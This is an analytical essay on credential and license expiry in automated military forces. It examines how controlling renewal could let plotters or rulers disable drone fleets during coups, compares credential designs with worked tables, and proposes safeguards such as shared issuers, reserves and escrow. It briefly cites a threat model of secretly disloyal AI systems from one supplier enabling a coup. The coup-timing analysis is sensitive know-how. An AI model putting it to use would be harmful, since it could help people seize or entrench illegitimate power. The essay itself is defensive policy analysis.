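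Soldiers have more options than machines when their supplies stop. They can share ammunition, pick up captured weapons or block a doorway with their bodies, but a drone that enforces its license can do nothing after the license lapses. Withholding renewal therefore leaves soldiers free to refuse an order but takes away much of their means to resist the people who gave it. In the Arab uprisings of 2011, which Bou Nassif studies, the Egyptian and Tunisian armies held back, while some units in Libya and Yemen defected. A unit that relied on licensed machines could still hold back without credentials, but if it defected, it would soon lose the use of those machines.

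Soldiers, however, can be talked out of fighting. During the confrontation in Damascus, the sheikhs of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to quit Rifaat's Defense Companies. If that force had consisted mostly of machines, the sheikhs would have had few people to call away, and withholding renewal might have been the best peaceful way to weaken it.

Technicians in the renewal office might also resist a cut-off they consider unlawful, by issuing the credentials anyway or at least warning the units. If a leader replaced the technicians with obedient AI, this protection would disappear as well.

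### Fuel, guards and rival armies

Rulers restricted their forces' supplies long before anyone could withhold a digital credential. Quinlivan mentions that Saudi Arabia commonly limited fuel for its air force's training flights, which limited how far pilots could fly. He gives no example of a regime that rationed ammunition to prevent a coup. Limiting fuel resembles issuing a short-lived credential because both give a unit enough for its approved task and little more, although a unit can hoard fuel.

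Fuel limits were a minor precaution compared with counterbalancing. Ülgül and Demir describe this as creating an armed counterweight to the military from forces with separate chains of command, such as border guards, secret police and bodyguards. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the country's borders and placed National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital. The National Guard's members came from tribes with long ties to the royal family.

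Researchers disagree about how well such precautions against coups work. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, cites several studies in which they made coups less likely. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that they gave rulers more time but left the general risk high. Powell (2014), in *Trading Coups for Civil War*, presents evidence that efforts to prevent coups make civil war more likely.

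Credentials would give a ruler a cheap way to counterbalance the regular army with the guards. The ruler could give the guards 90-day credentials, renewed every 60 days, and the army six-day ones, renewed every three. If renewal stopped for both, all the army's machines would be down by day 6, while the guards' would all work until day 30. The ruler would rely heavily on the guards, though, and Rifaat's example suggests that this can go wrong.

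An enemy could disable the army just as quickly by cutting it off from the renewal office. Syria accepted a similar weakness before its 1973 war with Israel. It gave its new T-62 tanks to the guards and two reserve divisions instead of the divisions that opened the attack. Egypt gave its T-62s to the brigades that led its offensive. The Syrian guards seem to have lost many of their T-62s on the third day, when two battalions attacked on their own.

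### A coup decided in three days

Suppose plotters control the renewal office and have a few armed units of their own. The coup will succeed or fail within three days. The units that oppose it rely on automated vehicles, with renewal dates spread evenly across the fleet. The endurance formula gives these results:

| | 90-day credentials, renewed every 60 days | 6-day credentials, renewed every 3 days |
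|---|---|---|
| Opposing vehicles down after three days, if refusals start with the coup | None | None |
| Opposing vehicles down after three days, if refusals start three days before the coup | None | All |
| How early refusals must start for every opposing vehicle to be down when the coup begins | 90 days | 6 days |
| Opposing vehicles down 60 days after the coup begins, if refusals start with it | Half | All |

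If credentials last 90 days, withholding renewal works too slowly to help in a coup. To disable every opposing vehicle by the first morning, the plotters would have to start refusing renewals three months ahead, which would give their opponents months to investigate.

Six-day credentials are much more useful to plotters who start early. If they begin refusing renewals three days before the coup, half the opposing vehicles are disabled halfway through the coup and all of them by its end. The opponents would see renewals fail in those first three days, but they might think the failures were accidental.

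Withholding renewal favours the side that plans the confrontation, because that side can stop renewals early enough for credentials to expire when the confrontation begins. In a coup, this is usually the side breaking the law. If a government surprised by a mutiny stops renewing six-day credentials when the mutiny begins, every mutinous vehicle could still be working when the struggle ends. To stop them in time, the government would need something like 24-hour credentials renewed every 12 hours, which would all lapse within a day. But a plotter in the renewal office could then disable the government's defenders just as quickly.

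Some confrontations last longer. Asad's forces deployed in Damascus on the night of 26 February 1984, and Rifaat sent the Defense Companies into the city in strength 33 days later. If the Defense Companies' machines had depended on 90-day credentials and Asad had stopped renewing them on the first night, only 5 per cent of the machines would have been down when Rifaat moved. With six-day credentials, all of them would have been down within a week.

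Long-lived credentials are more useful for consolidating power after a coup. The winners can renew credentials for units that submit and let the others' lapse, so that all the refused machines stop working by day 90. To achieve something similar after his brother Rifaat backed down, Asad had to send him to Moscow in late May, reduce the Defense Companies' strength and pay, and turn their core into a regular army division. With control of renewal, he could have disabled the force's equipment without first persuading its soldiers to hand it over.

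The delay before systems shut down is dangerous for the winners of a coup, because units that expect to be powerless by day 90 have a reason to fight on day 20, while their machines still work. A slow lapse could therefore restart the conflict that the coup seemed to have settled.

### Two forces with one root certificate

Another country might try to prevent coups by dividing its automated forces. If the army and the national guard have separate commanders and buy their AI from different companies, neither company can disable both forces. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend using several suppliers, so that secretly disloyal systems from one supplier would not be enough for a coup.

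In this example, however, both forces' machines accept only certificates that lead back to a single root owned by the defence ministry. The ministry signs an intermediate certificate for each company, and the company uses it to issue certificates to its own machines. These intermediate certificates last 60 days, and the ministry replaces them every 30.

If the ministry stops replacing the army's intermediate certificate, the whole army loses its valid chain on the same day, 30 to 60 days later. Intermediate certificates that lasted for years could delay this until the crisis was over. If the machines refuse to operate without a valid chain, the ministry can disable the army, the guard or both. By disabling both, it could hand control to a much smaller third force, such as a presidential bodyguard with rifles.

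The ministry presumably already had authority over the army, so controlling the root mainly increases its power over the guard. According to Quinlivan, a force meant to balance the army should report to the ruler through a channel other than the defence ministry. Here the guard's orders bypass the ministry, but the guard still depends on the ministry for its certificates. Both forces might miss this, because each force's supplier could truthfully say that it has no way to disable that force's systems.

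Davidson and colleagues recognise a similar problem with AI. Buying weapons from several manufacturers gives little protection if they all rely on one AI project, because that project could still subvert every weapon. They advise using several AI projects, but that would not help with the shared root, because the two companies in this example may already use several.

### The danger of foreign attack

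A leader who disables part of the army weakens the country's defences, and a hostile neighbour may take advantage. This risk should discourage any leader who fears foreign enemies more than rivals at home. It matters less to a lawful government facing a mutiny, because the mutinous units were not defending the country anyway.

Some rulers have worried more about rivals at home than about foreign enemies. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq appears to have kept one Republican Guard division in or near Baghdad throughout the ground fighting, and it never sent several newly forming guard divisions to Kuwait. Iraq lost the war, but Saddam Hussein survived the uprisings that followed and was still in power when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. This shows that a ruler may accept a weaker front line in exchange for safety at home. It is only a partial parallel to disabling suspect units, because the troops held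 back were loyal and still able to fight.

A serious foreign threat can force a leader to rely on troops he doesn't fully trust. In 1987, Iraq's leaders feared that they might lose their war with Iran and decided to expand the Republican Guard, which grew from about seven brigades to 28. To fill them, the regime had to recruit far beyond the president's trusted circle. A leader in that position who controlled renewal might have to renew credentials for units of doubtful loyalty to avoid defeat.

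Withholding renewal can also affect fewer units than keeping whole divisions at home. A leader could refuse renewal to a few battalions near the capital, leave the border forces alone and resume renewal within minutes if an enemy attacked. Renewal can resume only if the disabled units can still receive credentials, and an attacker would have a strong reason to jam their communications. Their commanders might also be slow to fight for a leader who had just disabled their weapons. An invader might be tempted if half the army lost its vehicles for three months, but rarely if two battalions lost theirs for three days. The threat of attack therefore seems more likely to limit how many units a leader disables, and for how long, than to rule out the practice.

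## Arrangements that stop one party from withholding renewal

Withholding renewal works only while all five conditions hold, so an owner can protect itself by breaking any one of them. But many ways of doing this also make a captured or mutinous unit harder to stop.

### Finding the end dates

The easiest measure would be for the supplier to list every credential in a system, with its end date, who issues the next one, and what stops working if the next one never arrives. The list doesn't remove any of the five conditions by itself, but it gives the owner time to remove the fourth by arranging a substitute.

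Ofcom now asks British operators how they manage the expiry of their certificates. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that make vendors' documentation a formal part of their proposals. The templates are meant to show that language models are ideologically neutral, but Pentagon officials could also use this procedure to ask vendors for a list of the dates when certificates and licenses expire. The guidance notes that companies closer to a model's developer generally have more information, so a reseller might be unable to complete the list.

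A list of certificates drawn from Ericsson's own records could easily have left out the one that failed in 2018, because only a subcontractor could view it.

Operators can check for an expiry date without relying on anyone's records by testing a spare unit with its clock set forward. According to Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999), GAO recommended forward and backward time tests before the year 2000, when many programs that stored years as two digits were expected to fail. On a spare Ericsson switch with the same monitoring function, any date after 6 December 2018 should have set off the restarts. SoftBank began installing the software 267 days before that date. Setting the clock six months ahead at that point would have found nothing, but setting it a year ahead would have revealed the fault almost nine months before it occurred. Engineers could then have found the exact day in nine more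 tests by halving the interval each time. They would not have known which certificate was responsible, but they could have asked Ericsson to find out.

The test needs a spare unit because changing the clock can disrupt other software. Sun Managers' *SUMMARY*, a system administrator's notes on year 2000 testing, warned that some licensing programs treat a clock set backwards as an attack. The administrator planned to keep licensed software off the test machines, which avoids the problem but leaves the licenses untested. An army would do better to get separate licenses for its spare unit. It would also need the issuer to supply certificates with future dates, because ordinary ones would expire during the test, which could hide another fault.

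The list is a security risk, since an enemy who knew when a brigade's credentials expired would know when to jam its communications. A dishonest supplier could also leave an item off the list, or write software that takes the date from satellites and ignores the clock the testers changed. Disclosure and testing therefore protect better against accidents than against a supplier who planned the lapse.

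### What stops at a lapse

An owner can weaken the second condition by limiting what a lapse disables. A weapon might lose the ability to fire but still navigate, communicate and protect itself with decoys or jamming.

A complete shutdown could make a drone in flight crash into a town, or stop an air defence battery from protecting a city. Letting a weapon keep working is dangerous if an enemy can pick it up and use it. A complete shutdown is usually best for a sea mine, because a live mine that nobody controls threatens every passing ship. The choice is harder for the battery. One compromise would let it keep firing at incoming missiles but not at aircraft, because a mistake is less likely to kill anyone friendly when the target is a missile. No single rule suits all of these weapons, because the balance between the two sides of the always/never dilemma is different for each.

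A grace period gives the crew time to correct a clerical error, but it also lets a captor use the system for that long. Its advantage over a longer credential is that the crew gets an unmistakable warning when the credential lapses. A drone can also check before take-off that its credential will not expire during the flight.

Partial shutdown also carries a security risk, because a captured drone that can still communicate may let the enemy listen to friendly messages. Its communication keys should expire even if its navigation keeps working. The designer also has to keep the functions separate, which Ericsson failed to do with its monitoring function.

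The renewal authority can still abuse a partial shutdown, which leaves vehicles able to drive and send messages but not shoot. Partial shutdown makes a lapse less deadly but not much less useful in a coup, because troops guarding a parliament are not much of an obstacle to plotters if the troops' vehicles can't shoot.

### Credentials held in reserve

An issuer can sign twelve certificates in advance, each valid for a different month of the coming year. An owner who holds all twelve can renew without the issuer, so the issuer can't disable the system by withholding renewal until the reserve runs out. If the issuer stops topping up a six-month reserve, the owner finds out with almost six months left.

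The security risk depends on where the owner keeps the reserve. If each drone carries its own, a drone out of contact can keep working, but so can a captured one. If the base keeps the reserve, someone who captures one drone gets only the current certificate, but a mutinous regiment that holds the base gets the whole reserve. Moving the reserve to a vault in the capital keeps it away from the regiment, but whoever runs the vault then has much the same power as the issuer.

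The certificates higher up the chain must also last as long as the reserve. If the issuer can revoke the stored certificates, connected drones may reject them. An owner could make its drones ignore revocation, but it would then lose one way to stop a thief.

Some systems allow little or no reserve, such as Petrie's 2025 chip design and radios that share secret keys.

### Several issuers

The third condition fails if more than one party can renew. Suppose there are n issuers and a drone accepts a credential that any k of them have approved. If b issuers refuse, n − b remain, and renewal fails when n − b is less than k. Blocking renewal therefore takes at least n − k + 1 issuers.

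To compare arrangements, suppose each issuer independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a loyal unit and a 10 per cent chance of approving a unit that it should refuse, such as a mutinous one. (Both figures are illustrative.)

| Arrangement | Issuers needed to renew | Issuers needed to block | Chance that a loyal unit is blocked | Chance that a mutinous unit gets renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
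| One issuer | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| One of two | 1 | 2 | 1% | 19% |
| Two of two | 2 | 1 | 19% | 1% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If either of two issuers can renew a certificate alone, blocking renewal takes both, but a mutinous unit has to persuade, bribe or rob only one. If both must approve renewal, either issuer can stop a mutinous unit, but either can also disable a loyal one. With n issuers, the number needed to renew and the number needed to block add up to n + 1. For a fixed number of issuers, making renewal easier therefore weakens control over misuse by as much as it strengthens protection against refusal. Requiring two of three issuers improves on a single issuer in both respects because the added issuers raise both numbers from one to two.

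The improvement depends on the issuers being independent. If one government can give orders to two of the three, it can block renewal alone and also renew whichever units it likes. The drones must also hold each issuer's public key separately. If all three issuers depend on certificates from one root, the root's owner can cut them off, as the defence ministry could in the example of the army and the national guard.

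Even if the three issuers are independent, two of them could agree to renew only for their friends, though such a plot would need two offices rather than one. The drawback in ordinary times is that two offices have to be reachable for every renewal, and all three have to guard their signing keys.

### Law and contract

Contracts mostly affect the fifth condition. They rarely prevent an authority from refusing renewal, but they can make refusal expensive or give the owner a fallback. American defence practice has examples of both, but also some large gaps.

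A perpetual license gives the buyer a permanent right to use the software. It protects the buyer from a withheld renewal only if the software also stops checking the date, as VMware's paying customers found in 2008. The security drawback is that a stolen copy without a date check also works indefinitely.

American agencies have a particular reason to avoid yearly licenses, which can lapse even when the supplier wants to renew them. According to a notice on govinfo, automatic renewal can break the law by committing money that Congress has not yet provided. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's civilian buying, therefore has a standard clause, *Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (2018), that rules out renewal without an official's express consent. If that official is on furlough, the license may not be renewed in time.

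The same clause bars a supplier from revoking or suspending the government's rights on its own. If the supplier thinks an agency has broken the agreement, it must pursue a legal claim and keep performing in the meantime. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that contracts under the ordinary defence procurement rules must contain a similar duty to keep performing.

A supplier that lets a contract end has not revoked or suspended anything. Under Project Maven, Google supplied the Pentagon with software that identified objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel the work. Google declined, and Trope thinks it probably had no right to cancel, though the contract is not public. Google later chose not to seek follow-on contracts. A duty to supply could have kept Google working only until the contract ended.

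The duty may also be missing. The Pentagon buys much new technology through "other transactions", which are agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. According to Lawfare, the protections in these agreements are whatever the parties negotiate.

A buyer can also ask for advance notice of non-renewal. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal that would require at least 30 days' notice before a contractor replaces a language model or its provider. The proposal concerns changes during a contract, but a similar term could cover a decision not to renew. The notice period should be at least as long as the time needed to replace the system, minus the time the system can run after renewal stops. An army that needs 180 days to replace a system, and can keep it running for 60 days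 after renewal stops, needs at least 120 days' notice.

Rights to the model would let an army keep improving it after the supplier leaves. Under Pentagon guidance of August 2025, which Trope analyses, officials who plan to retrain a model should consider how they will secure rights to its training data and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Such rights break the third condition for future versions, provided the army has the skills and computers to train them. But many developers treat the weights as their most valuable secret, and Trope expects some to refuse to bid. Each extra copy also gives an enemy another chance to steal the weights. An army that can retrain a model can also remove the supplier's safety restrictions, which may be what the supplier fears.

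As a compromise, the supplier can place material in escrow with a third party, who releases it at a set time or after a set event, such as the supplier going out of business. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) suggests escrow, or an option to buy at a price agreed in advance, for data that the military will probably never need but could not safely do without if it did. To protect against withheld renewal, the contract would have to list refusal to renew as a trigger for release.

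If the drones load only software that the supplier has signed, the army also needs the deposit to include the supplier's signing key or a way to make the drones trust a different one. Anyone who stole the deposit from the escrow agent might then be able to sign software for the whole fleet. If the agent is in the supplier's own country, the government there could also order it not to release anything.

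Even so, a deposit made in advance protects a buyer better than a promise to deliver later. The guidebook warns that the department cannot force a company to perform a contract that the company has decided to break. It reports finding no case in which the Court of Federal Claims had ordered a contractor to hand over technical data or software under a defence contract. The government has special powers, such as those under the Defense Production Act, that a foreign buyer would lack.

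The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) goes further than any of these terms. It directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Because the directive covers the ability to disable a system, a company's promise never to use that ability should not be enough. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute.

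The memorandum does not restrict the government's ability to disable AI systems. Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, and a week later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign customers. An ally's contract with an American supplier gives little protection against such an order. Inside the United States, the memorandum could concentrate control over renewal, because an agency that takes that control from a company may keep it.

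Companies had proposed a missile defence that they would own and the Pentagon would pay to use. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a section of Congress's annual defence bill that appears to reject this ownership arrangement, but notes that the bill does not address similar subscriptions for surveillance and targeting software.

### Three designs for one drone unit

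Imagine a unit with 100 armed drones that needs at least 60 of them to do its job. The drones come from a foreign supplier. If renewal stops, the army can convert them all to its own credentials in 75 days, using software and keys from an escrow deposit. Renewal dates are evenly spread. The army is choosing between three designs:

- **Short credentials.** The supplier alone issues 30-day credentials and renews them every 15 days. At a lapse, a drone on the ground will not take off.
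- **Long credentials.** The supplier alone issues 180-day credentials and renews them every 30 days. A lapse has the same effect.
- **Shared renewal.** Credentials last 30 days, with renewal every 15. Any two of three issuers can renew: the supplier, the defence ministry and an office that answers to parliament. The base holds enough signed credentials to continue renewals for 60 days. At a lapse, a drone can't fire, but it can still fly and communicate.

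The endurance formula gives the following results. For shared renewal, the reserve delays every failure by 60 days.

| | Short credentials | Long credentials | Shared renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block renewal | The supplier | The supplier | Any two issuers |
| At least 60 armed drones available until | Day 21 | Day 162 | Day 81 |
| Shortage before conversion on day 75 | 54 days | None | None |
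| Longest time a captured drone can fire | 30 days | 180 days | 30 days |
| Longest time a mutinous unit with its base can fire | 30 days | 180 days | 90 days |

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from capture but give the supplier, or its government, real power over the unit. Thirty days' notice would only reduce the shortage of drones from 54 days to 24. Long-lived credentials remove the shortage, but an enemy could use a captured drone for six months. That might be acceptable for drones that rarely leave friendly territory, but hardly for those the unit expects to lose every week.

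Shared renewal looks best for this unit. The supplier can't cut the unit off on its own, and if two issuers refuse, the army can finish the conversion six days before it runs short. A captured drone stops firing as soon as it would with short-lived credentials, though the enemy could still fly it and fit its own explosives.

The main disadvantage is that a mutinous unit with the reserve could fight for 90 days instead of 30. This would matter a good deal in a two-month standoff, but not in a three-day coup, since none of the designs would disable a single drone in time. The government could shorten the 90 days by keeping half the reserve elsewhere, but then at least 60 drones would be available only until day 51, and the unit would be short for 24 days.

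Shared renewal also does not prevent some abuses. A president could still block renewal by controlling the ministry and winning over the parliamentary office, or with the supplier's help. A hard-coded end date in the drones' software would defeat all three designs, so the army still needs the list and the clock test.

The result also depends heavily on the escrow deposit. If the conversion took a year without the deposit, the base would need a reserve that continued renewals for 344 days to keep 60 drones armed until then. A mutinous unit that seized the reserve could keep firing for up to 374 days.
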